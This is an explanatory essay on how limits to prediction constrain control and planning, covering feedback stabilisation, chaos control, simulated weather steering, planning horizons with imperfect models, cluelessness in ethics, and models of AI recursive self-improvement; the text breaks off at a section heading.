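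Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that the smallest workable number of messages is the first whole number above the factor a, so a factor of 5 requires six. If random disturbances move the ball by up to 1 mm at each step, six messages are enough to keep it within 6 mm of the mark. When the factor is below 2, the controller needs only a single bit, indicating which side of the mark the ball is on. The proof also allows for rare, very large shocks. The controller checks from time to time whether the ball has escaped and, if so, searches ever wider ranges until it finds it.

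Forecasting the ball's position 100 steps ahead would take about 232 bits of extra precision at the start, meaning a starting error 10⁷⁰ times smaller than the error the agent could tolerate at the end. No instrument could achieve that. A controller uses about as much information over the same 100 steps, but it collects two or three bits at a time, from measurements an ordinary camera could make.

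Most real systems can be unstable in more than one direction. For linear systems, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the required data rate as the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors for all the unstable directions. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that when the agent is unsure of the growth factors, the required rate also depends on the size of that uncertainty. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) describes a strategy that works with a finite number of bits even when the growth factor varies at random, so the agent does not always need to know the factor in advance.

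### Turning information into order

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a similar limit in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a system's state is. A controller creates order when it lowers the entropy. Their bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with feedback, and ΔH_open is the most it could achieve without looking at the system. I(X; C) is the information that the controller has gathered about the system's state. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one additional bit.

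Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can only flip it or leave it alone. If the agent can't see the switch, nothing it does will change the 50% chance that the switch is on. If it can see the switch, it can make sure the switch is always off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 89% of the time supplies half a bit of information. An agent that trusts this sensor ends up with the switch off 89% of the time, which removes half a bit of uncertainty. A more intelligent agent might waste less of its information, but it could not remove more bits of uncertainty than its sensor supplies.

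Some actions create order without any information. A ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it lands, so an agent that can build the bowl doesn't have to observe where the ball lands.

### Requisite variety and the good regulator

A controller also needs enough different responses. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose twelve kinds of accident can block a city's roads, and the traffic controllers have four plans. If each plan gives a different result for every kind of accident, the controllers can't reduce the number of possible results below three (12/4). To get the same result every time, they would need twelve plans. They would need fewer if a plan, like the bowl, gave the same result for several kinds of accident.

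Ashby later made a stronger claim with Roger Conant. Their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, presents a theorem about regulators, which are devices that keep a system's outcomes steady. If the title were right, control might require much of the knowledge that forecasting does.

The good regulator theorem proves less than the title of the original paper suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators that are no more complex than necessary, so other good regulators need not be models. Its definition of a model is also very weak, since a table listing one response for each state of the system would qualify. "Good" means only that the outcome varies as little as possible, so a broken thermostat that kept a room at exactly 5 °C would be a good regulator.

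Virgo and colleagues prove a different version. Whenever an agent keeps things within a desired range, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it senses more. But they accept that these beliefs may be trivial. An agent in a very forgiving environment might "believe" only that its usual response will work. The new theorem therefore doesn't show that a controller must be able to forecast. The agent with the ball needs to know the ball's rough position and the growth factor, but it doesn't need to know the ball's long-term path.

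### Tiny pushes in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, small pushes grow as quickly as small errors do. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) uses this to keep a chaotic system on a chosen path. Such a system typically has infinitely many unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that it would follow forever if it started exactly on one. Left alone, it comes close to each orbit now and then and drifts away again. The method is to choose an orbit, wait until the system comes near it, and make slight adjustments to keep it there.

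A simple example is the chaotic rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x). If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, but any small deviation roughly doubles at each step. Suppose an agent can change the multiplier 4 by up to 0.01. When x is 0.7505, doing nothing gives 0.7490 at the next step, while raising the multiplier to 4.0053 gives 0.74999, which removes nearly all of the error. Changes this small work only if x is within about 0.0009 of 0.75, and x takes about 700 steps on average to get that close. If the agent could change the multiplier by only 0.001, it would wait about ten times as long.

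Ott and colleagues could estimate everything their method requires from a record of the system's past behaviour, so they didn't need its equations. In their analysis, low noise did no harm, but stronger noise occasionally knocked the system off its orbit, and the controller then had to wait for it to come back. They argued that chaos can be an advantage, because small pushes can hold a chaotic system on any one of many orbits but hardly affect a system that already repeats one stable cycle. Within months, experimenters had used the method to hold a physical system on two different orbits and switch between them at will.

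The method can only select from orbits that the system already has, and the controller must react faster than the system moves away from the chosen orbit. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, extended the method to faster systems by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead. This gives the controller more time, but it must predict further ahead.

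An agent can hold other unstable systems in place without measuring them. If the pivot of a rigid pendulum vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum stands upright and recovers from a small knock. For a small weight on a light 20 cm rod, with the pivot moving 1 cm above and below its middle position, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. Fast vibration can also hold up a double pendulum, which moves chaotically when it swings freely.

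### Steering simulated weather

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that large computers would let people control the weather. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* gives the usual summary of his view, which the physicist Freeman Dyson worded from his recollection of a talk: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

Early attempts on real storms were discouraging. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in September 1961 an aircraft released silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds nearby. Project Stormfury ran further tests until the early 1980s but never confirmed a robust effect. Hurricanes often weaken on their own, so it was hard to tell what the seeding had done.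 An agent can use feedback to correct errors in the storm's state, but to learn whether an intervention works, it still needs some idea of what would have happened without it.

Researchers now test weather control in simulations, where one run of a model stands in for nature and the controller receives only imperfect observations of it. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) uses Lorenz's three-variable model from 1963, whose path loops around one wing of a butterfly shape and switches unpredictably to the other. The controller is meant to keep the path in one wing. It repeatedly runs three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any of them shows a switch, it gives the simulated nature a series of small pushes, based on the difference between a forecast that switches and one that does not.

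Pushes less than 4% as large as the typical observation error kept 39 of 40 runs in the chosen wing for more than 100 loops, even though the forecasts covered only about four loops. Forecasts of less than about two and a half loops nearly always led to failure, because the controller did not detect a coming switch in time. Only 2 of 40 runs succeeded when the pushes were less than half as strong, and 21 of 40 when they were ten times as strong. In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) then used small pushes to avoid extreme events in another simplified model.

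RIKEN's *Taming the Butterfly* (2026) describes Miyoshi's general principle from this work, which is that a controller would use pushes to make nature follow a chosen run of a model, much as forecasters use observations to keep a model close to nature. The mathematics is similar, but the practical task differs because a forecaster can change every number in a model, while nobody can adjust every part of the atmosphere.

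Sawada and colleagues tried a more realistic case, a simulated tropical cyclone on a grid with 5 km spacing. Each hour for three days, their controller chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The storm weakened in five of the six settings, all except the one that confined the removal to the smallest area. In the successful runs with small areas, the controller removed vapour about 250 km from the storm's centre. Sawada and colleagues estimate that each removal might need to cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 for an earlier proposal to cool the ocean surface.

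The pushes were still large, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25 to 50%. The controller also had much better observations than any real forecaster, and it used the same model that generated the storm. It aimed only to raise the central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Sawada and colleagues say they have not shown that anyone could do this to a real cyclone.

The newest theoretical result explains why local control of the weather is likely to be brief. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, considers a controller that acts only inside a target region. Outside it, the difference between the actual and the desired weather grows exponentially and flows in across the boundary. If the pushes are strong, the controller can keep the error inside below its starting size for about

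T = (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ)E_in / (bE_out)].

Here λ is the rate at which errors grow outside, and γ is the rate at which the pushes suppress them inside. E_in and E_out are the starting errors inside and outside, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside. As in the formula for the prediction horizon, the time grows only logarithmically. Even when γ is much larger than λ, doubling γ adds only about as much time as an outside error takes to double.

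Sawada tested whether pushes could make one simulated chaotic flow follow another, using 100 pairs of flows. Strong, closely spaced pushes across the whole area succeeded. The same pushes in a region covering 1/256 of the area worked only briefly. Control lasted longer when the desired flow differed from the actual one mainly inside that region. Sawada concludes that a controller would have to keep choosing new targets close to what the weather was already doing, and that steering the whole atmosphere along a chosen path is infeasible.

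Finding the right push also takes a lot of computation. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes diverting dangerous weather with well-timed small pushes, but says that searching for the best ones in a full model of the atmosphere is computationally impractical. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses machine-learning weather models because they run much faster. But a model that, like Pangu-Weather, doesn't reproduce the rapid growth of small disturbances would underestimate what a tiny push can do, including the harm from a badly aimed one.

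### Staying away from the chaos

An agent can also avoid the parts of the world that are hard to predict. AI Impacts observes that expert pinball players do this instead of trying to calculate how the ball will bounce among the disks. They catch the ball with a flipper, almost stopping it, and then shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. The ball spends most of its time where its path is predictable, so small errors have little chance to grow. Some ramps release extra balls after several uses, and AI Impacts guesses that designers added this to bring back some of the chaos.

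People also avoid what they can't predict outside games. A pilot flies around a thunderstorm without predicting its gusts, and a family that builds on a hill doesn't need to know which year the river will flood. But the agent has to know roughly where the unpredictable region begins, and it gives up whatever it could have gained there. It also may not be able to stay out, because a weaker opponent who expects to lose a predictable contest has a reason to make it chaotic.

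### Where feedback fails

Feedback control works only if the agent gets measurements in time, can act strongly enough to overcome the growing error, and can still reverse the error after noticing it. The X-29 met these conditions as long as its computers worked. Stein (2003) warned control engineers that automatic control lets people run unstable systems that diverge too fast for manual control, and that mistakes in such systems can have "dire consequences".

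Delayed information can make an epidemic hard to control. If infections double every three days and test results reflect infections from twelve days ago, there are already sixteen times as many new infections as the results suggest. In *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, Casella (2020) found that strong, early measures could suppress an outbreak, but that attempts to hold infections at a moderate level could fail because of the delay, the fast growth and the uncertainty about each measure's effects. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) uses a simple model in which the authorities continually adjust restrictions, and finds that control becomes unstable when the delay exceeds about 1.6 times the average infectious period. The authorities then tighten the rules after a wave has grown large and relax them too late, which sets up the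 next wave. A superintelligence could analyse the reports instantly, but the reports would still lag behind infections because people take days to develop symptoms.

Ecological systems can fail all of the conditions at once. As the cod off Newfoundland declined in the 1980s, the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals, so trawlers kept catching them at rates that hid the decline. Canada took the strongest action available in 1992 by closing the fishery, but the cod recovered so slowly that the ban lasted 32 years. Similarly, Miyoshi and Sun write that large-scale climate engineering is controversial because it might have unexpected side effects that nobody could reverse.

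Societies are also harder to control because people notice when somebody is steering them. Lucas argued that a policy can change the relationships it relies on, so an intervention that worked last year may have a weaker or opposite effect this year. The controller can keep measuring and adjusting, as central banks do with interest rates, but this works better when people want the same result as the controller. Opponents can hide their actions from its sensors, or wait until it has committed itself before they react.

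Feedback can help even with an action that happens only once, if the action consists of many steps. A Moon lander descends only once, but it can correct its course hundreds of times on the way down. An agent that releases a self-spreading organism or starts a war can measure what follows and respond to it, but it can't undo the first step, so it has to decide whether to take that step based on its forecast alone.

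## How far ahead should an agent plan with an imperfect model?

An agent plans with a model, meaning whatever inside the agent predicts the results of its actions. The model will be wrong in places, and its errors accumulate over a plan. If each step goes as predicted 99% of the time, all the steps of a 10-step plan do so about 90% of the time, and all the steps of a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time. A longer plan takes more consequences into account, but its later steps depend on less reliable predictions.

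### The simulation lemma

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced what is now a standard result on how much these errors can matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn to earn rewards.

The agent acts in a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step it takes an action, earns a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value V of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It gives the agent an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Since no step earns more than 1, H is also the highest possible value.

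The agent's model has its own rewards and probabilities, and it predicts a value V̂ for the same policy. Let ε be the model's largest error about the reward for a step, and let p be the largest share of probability that it ever assigns to the wrong next states. The lemma states that

|V − V̂| ≤ εH + γpH².

To prove the lemma, let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. An error about the current reward contributes at most ε to the gap. An error about the next state contributes at most γpH, because it affects a share p of the probability and values range from 0 to H. The gap between V and V̂ in the next state contributes at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γpH + γD, and solving for D gives the result.

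The total effect of errors in predicting the next state grows with the square of H because such an error can occur at any of about H steps and affect the rewards of about H steps after it. An error in predicting a reward affects only that reward, so the total effect of these errors grows in proportion to H.

Suppose the model gets every reward right and misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. At a horizon of 10 steps, the error bound is 0.9 out of a highest possible value of 10. At 100 steps, it is 99 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing about the accuracy of the model's estimate. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods run their models for fewer than 10 steps at a time.

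*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the classic bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. The classic bound counts probability that the model has already misplaced as if it could be misplaced again. With a 1% error per step, at least 0.99ᵗ of the probability is still correctly placed after t steps. Accounting for this lowers the bound to 8% of the highest possible value at 10 steps and 50% at 100.

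No general bound can be lower than that. For example, a machine might earn 1 at every step until it breaks down for good, with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. With γ at 0.99, a model that leaves out breakdowns predicts a value of 100, but the true value is about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this that progress has to come from training models differently, not from further analysis of the bound.

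An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the bound, for the same reason that it can lose up to 2ε when its estimates of V(a) are off by ε. This maximum loss is about a sixth of the highest possible value when the agent plans 10 steps ahead, and nearly all of it at 100 steps.

These are worst cases, because errors about states the agent never visits do no harm. The lemma is also a poor guide to chaotic systems, because it treats a slightly wrong prediction as completely wrong. A model that always places a pinball very slightly off its true position has a p of 1, even though its forecasts are good for several bounces. In such systems, the exponential growth of small errors sets the horizon.

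### Why a shorter plan can be better

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with an inaccurate model can get more reward by planning less far ahead. This can be true even when the agent has plenty of computing power and cares about the later rewards it ignores.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" compares long-range planning to overfitting, which happens when a statistical model is so flexible that it fits the noise in its data. An agent that cares only about the next reward has one policy to consider, which is to take the largest immediate reward. As the discount factor γ rises, later rewards count for more, and more policies could be the best one, depending on the transition probabilities. The agent is then more likely to choose a policy that looks good only because of noise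 in its data.

Suppose the true horizon is H*, the agent plans with a shorter horizon H, and it has seen the result of each action in each state n times. With high probability, its loss from planning this way is at most

(H* − H) + 2H²√(L/2n),

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of policies that could be best at horizon H. The first term is the cost of ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as H grows. The second is the cost of the model's errors, and it grows with H. If L stayed fixed, four times as much data would double the horizon at which the bound is lowest.

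To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and a true γ of 0.99. For each MDP they created many sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 records, with ten random actions per record. An agent built its model by counting the outcomes in one set, then planned with various values of γ. The best value averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which means looking only two or three steps ahead. It rose with the amount of data.

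These numbers would not apply to most real problems. In a small random world, the state soon depends very little on what the agent did a few steps ago, so there is little to gain from planning further ahead. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) identifies features of the rewards and of the transition probabilities that limit how much reward an agent loses by making short plans with an accurate model.

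The same pattern appears when the agent lacks computing time instead of data. Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner on RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover searches for valuable rocks. The planner had an accurate simulator but could simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of futures.

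Experiments with a newer kind of model gave similar results. On four simulated control tasks, *HaM-World* (2026) varied how far a planner looked ahead without changing its trained model. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, results on three of the tasks were 8.8 to 85.8% worse than at the planner's usual 6, and planning took more than three times as long. The planner observes the true state after every step and then plans again, so it can complete a long task with short plans. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) found that shorter horizons may help especially when the agent sees only part of the state.

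An agent can find a suitable horizon from its own data by building a model from two-thirds of its records, planning with several horizons, and checking the resulting policies against the remaining third. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, this did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. A short plan can also take into account what comes after it. Chess programs, for example, stop searching after a certain number of moves and score the position they have reached, using features that have tended to lead to wins.

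### Long goals require an accurate model

Many AI systems have no explicit model and learn by trial and error what to do in each situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, at least in a simple class of environments, even these systems must learn to make predictions to become good at long tasks.

Their environments have a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer. Suppose that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone reveal each transition probability P to within

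√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on giving the agent either-or goals. For example, to learn how often a robot's repair step works, one could ask the robot to make the step work either more than 30 times in 100 attempts or at most 30 times, and see which goal it pursues. Repeating this with other numbers shows where the robot switches goals, which reveals the probability implicit in its behaviour.

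If an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate and a transition has a 50% chance, the error is at most 25 percentage points when n is 10 and 7.5 points when n is 100. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

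The simulation lemma implies that an agent with an accurate enough model can make good long plans. The theorem is roughly the converse, that an agent that reliably achieves long-horizon goals must have an accurate model. Jiang and colleagues advise agents without one to use a shorter horizon. This helps an agent plan as well as it can with a poor model, but can't make it good at goals that require a better one.

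The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. The theorem also doesn't apply to a feedback controller that only keeps a ball on a mark, since it doesn't have to achieve a wide range of goals that take many steps.

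A world model also does not have to capture every aspect of the environment, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. The states in the theorem could be as coarse as "jammed" and "clear". A competent agent may even be unaware of rare dangers. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a breakdown. With n at 100 and δ at 10%, the theorem allows an error of about 0.5 percentage points, so the agent may behave as if there were no risk. Yet if it takes the action 100 times, the chance of at least one breakdown is almost 10%.

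Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, they expect that the agent will have to learn while acting, no faster than the world responds.

### Waiting before an irreversible act

Learning as it goes works well for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that it is considering an act it can't undo, which gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. Acting now is worth

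0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the agent can learn the outcome first by giving up 1 unit of value, it will act only when the outcome is good, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. The information is worth up to 4, the expected loss it avoids. If the agent could undo the act without loss as soon as things went wrong, it could try the act and would not need a test.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. A test that is right 90% of the time makes the choice worth 5.8, but one that is right less than 75% of the time adds less value than the 1 unit it uses up. Even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for if the opportunity has more than a 37.5% chance of disappearing in the meantime, perhaps because a rival takes it.

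The agent also has to know that the loss is possible. If its model leaves the loss out, the agent expects a guaranteed gain of 10 and sees no reason to run a test. The same happens if the loss is 15 steps away and the agent plans only 10 steps ahead. So a short horizon, which often protects an agent from its model's errors, can be dangerous when an act is irreversible. The agent could keep its plans short and add a penalty for any act that removes later options, but it would have to guess how large the penalty should be.

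### Effects beyond any horizon

Some effects come later than any agent could plan for. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that, because of these effects, consequences give us little reason to recommend one act over another. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he reasoned that many important actions, and a very large number of trivial ones, influence which people will be born, and that the effects then spread in ways nobody can trace. The foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean" by comparison.

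In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people's journeys by a few seconds, which can be enough to change which child someone conceives that day. The lives of that child and the child's descendants are then effects of the decision to help.

Greaves argues that an act's later effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects don't actually cancel out either. If an act had 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, together they would typically make it about 80 units better or worse. She therefore accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

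An agent that cannot foresee the distant effects of its actions can still compare their expected values. For every story in which helping an old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The agent should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel in the comparison and the agent can choose based on the foreseeable effects.

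Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them. Applying the principle can lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the probability that it is red is 50% when you consider only "red" and "not red", but 10% when you list ten colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only an unrestricted version, and that some version must be right, since people rely on one for coin tosses and in interpreting medical trials. Her reply is convincing for the old lady, because the two stories match in every detail.

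Other cases lack this symmetry. Charities that hand out bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, which also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments for thinking this change is good in the long run and for thinking it is bad. Greaves says that in these complex cases we have reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. The reasons differ in kind, so an agent can't cancel them against each other as it can with the stories about the dictator.

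Greaves explores the idea that a rational agent should sometimes hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donation has a direct benefit of 1 unit and a population effect of either +10 or −10. If the reasonable probabilities that this effect is good run from 40% to 60%, the expected value of the donation runs from −1 to 3. Under one rule she considers, the agent may either donate or not, because neither option is better across the whole range. But she allows that a sceptic may be right that the agent should just settle on one probability and act on it.

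*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman on statistical grounds, arguing that we can recommend certain patterns of action without tracing the effects of each act because those patterns tend to have better consequences. This is a good reason to keep promises and vaccinate children. It is less helpful for effects a thousand years away, because nobody has statistics on them.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

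So far we have assumed that the agent can list the possible outcomes. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that real agents can't, a problem known as unawareness. Some outcomes have never occurred to them, and they can describe others only vaguely. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), he proposes giving each option a set of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the missing details. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every way of filling them in.

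DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, concludes that someone who wants the best total consequences for everyone, everywhere and at all times, isn't justified on those grounds in preferring any act to any other. The person can still act on other values, such as honesty or compassion. The argument is also much weaker for narrower goals. For example, a navigation service trying to shorten trips this year has plenty of experience of what can go wrong.

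One objection is that unknown good and bad outcomes should cancel, as they do in Greaves's simple cases. DiGiovanni replies that discovering one new possibility should change what we believe about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry between good and bad. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that nobody has shown where an agent's understanding becomes too coarse to act on. In its example, an agent could surely be justified in not pressing a button that would certainly cause an overall catastrophe.

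de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary probability theory, which many philosophers think can't handle new possibilities. On her account, becoming aware of a possibility means drawing a finer distinction than before, and the theory has room for that. This removes a technical obstacle, but it doesn't supply the probabilities an agent needs before it has drawn the distinction.

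*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) argues that unawareness is often just unfinished thinking. For example, someone might know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide. They might still never have connected the two facts and realized that a campaign against beef could increase suffering. Chess players overlook the consequences of moves in the same way.

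West proposes a way to decide when to stop thinking. Let v be the estimated advantage of one act over another, and R the expected squared change in that estimate if the agent went on thinking forever. If the agent can't predict in which direction it will change its mind, the probability that further thought would reverse the ranking is at most

1 / (1 + v²/R).

When v is three times √R, this is 10%. The chess program Stockfish does something similar, searching longer when its top-ranked move keeps changing.

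The weak point is R, which the agent has to estimate from how its opinion has changed so far. A commenter on the essay points out that chess programs have tuned their rules on huge numbers of games, while the future may not resemble anything an agent has seen. West agrees that R could be large and that the formula doesn't cover missing facts.

The debate is still open. A competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays, but Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. In another essay, *The Learning Trap*, simulated agents that explored and then adapted did better over long horizons than agents that held back until they were sure, because the cautious agents never learned anything. But when a decision came only once and without feedback, their best guesses did no better than coin flips.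 These simulations are simple and assume that agents survive exploring, which may not be true of an irreversible act.

### Which of these problems would greater intelligence shrink?

Greater intelligence helps most when the agent already has the facts it needs. A more intelligent agent could search deeper with an accurate simulator, as Jiang and colleagues' planner did with more computing time, and would notice sooner when two things it knew implied a third. It would therefore have much less unawareness of West's kind, but still some.

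A better reasoner would also learn a more accurate model from the same data, which would let it plan further ahead. By the simulation lemma, if the misplaced probability falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, the horizon at which about a tenth of the value is at risk grows from 10 steps to 100. The same gain in precision would extend the horizon far less in a chaotic system. But the data limit how accurate the model can become, and rare events are the hardest to learn about because few records include them.

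Even a superintelligent agent could not predict which children will be born because someone helped an old lady across the road. If Greaves is right, the agent can choose well without knowing. Researchers can address part of the bednet problem by measuring how birth rates respond when fewer children die. But whether a larger population is better depends partly on the agent's values, which better predictions alone would not settle.

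Missing facts can also keep an agent from considering an outcome at all. When manufacturers began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930, nobody considered that they might damage the ozone layer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out the danger in 1974, using laboratory measurements of how chlorine reacts with ozone and evidence that CFCs were building up in the air. A superintelligence in 1930 might have guessed that such stable gases would drift up into the stratosphere, and asked for experiments on what they would do there. A delay of a few years would probably have been worthwhile, since CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

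## Do limits on prediction slow recursive self-improvement?

A superintelligence that had to wait years for an experiment on refrigerants could use the time to make itself more intelligent. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than any human at designing machines would design an even better one, which could then do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a related term, recursive self-improvement, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

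Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and nobody knows how long it would last. If it lasted weeks, people would have little time to correct mistakes. But an AI improving its own design has to find out which changes will help, and if that is hard to predict, takeoff might last years or decades.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as

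dI/dt = O/R.

Here I is the system's intelligence, and O is optimisation power, the effort put into improving it. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance makes intelligence rise twice as fast.

Some of the effort can come from the system itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, follows Bostrom in writing O = αI + β, where αI is what the system contributes and β is what outsiders such as human researchers contribute. If recalcitrance R stays constant, intelligence I grows exponentially. For example, if α, β and R are all 1 and the system starts at I = 1, then dI/dt = I + 1, so I = 2e^t − 1, which reaches about 296 at t = 5.

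### Benthall's argument from prediction

Benthall thought that recursive self-improvement was unlikely to cause an intelligence explosion. He argued that getting better at a task, including self-improvement, partly means getting better at predicting what will happen in it. If prediction is very hard to improve, an AI that can change only itself will not undergo an intelligence explosion.

He modelled a predictor with Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D is

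P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D),

where P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gave H before it saw the data. An agent that uses this rule can improve its predictions in four ways:

| What the agent improves | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | It cannot be better than exact |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
| The prior | The agent cannot improve it by thinking |
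| The data | No known limit, but the agent has to get them from the world |

An agent could change its prior at random, but any good reason for a change would have to come from data, so the agent would just be learning in the ordinary way. More data does not always help, though. For example, a navigation service that recorded only motorway trips would become steadily more confident about a city it had mostly not seen.

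An AI that rewrites its own code will eventually run out of improvements, and after that it needs better hardware and data to improve further. Benthall concluded that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

### What if each improvement is harder than the last?

Benthall also questioned whether recalcitrance would stay constant. An AI would probably find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes

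dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d).

As I grows, b and d matter less and less, and the speed approaches a/c. If a, b and d are 1, c is 0.5, and I again starts at 1, the speed is 1.33 at first and can never exceed 2. At t = 5, I is about 9.4, compared with 296 when recalcitrance was constant, and is already growing almost linearly.

Benthall writes that the speed approaches its limit from below, but this holds only if ad is greater than bc. If outsiders contribute four times as much, so that b is 4, the speed starts at 3.33 and falls towards 2. Growth is linear in the long run either way, so the error does not affect his conclusion.

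The assumption that recalcitrance grows as fast as effort matters much more. Suppose effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance to I^r, so that dI/dt = I^(1−r). If I starts at 1, then at t = 5 it reaches 148 if r is 0, about 12 if r is ½, 6 if r is 1 and 3.3 if r is 2. If r is −½, so that each improvement makes the next one easier, the equation makes I infinite at t = 2, and some physical limit would have to stop the growth before then. Benthall has a plausible reason to think r is above zero, but he offers no evidence about its size.

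Benthall points out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, so it is also unclear what "linear" means here. When intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same machine's growth could be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Linear growth isn't necessarily slow, since the five units of time in which the system went from 1 to 9.4 could be five months or five centuries.

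### How far away are the limits?

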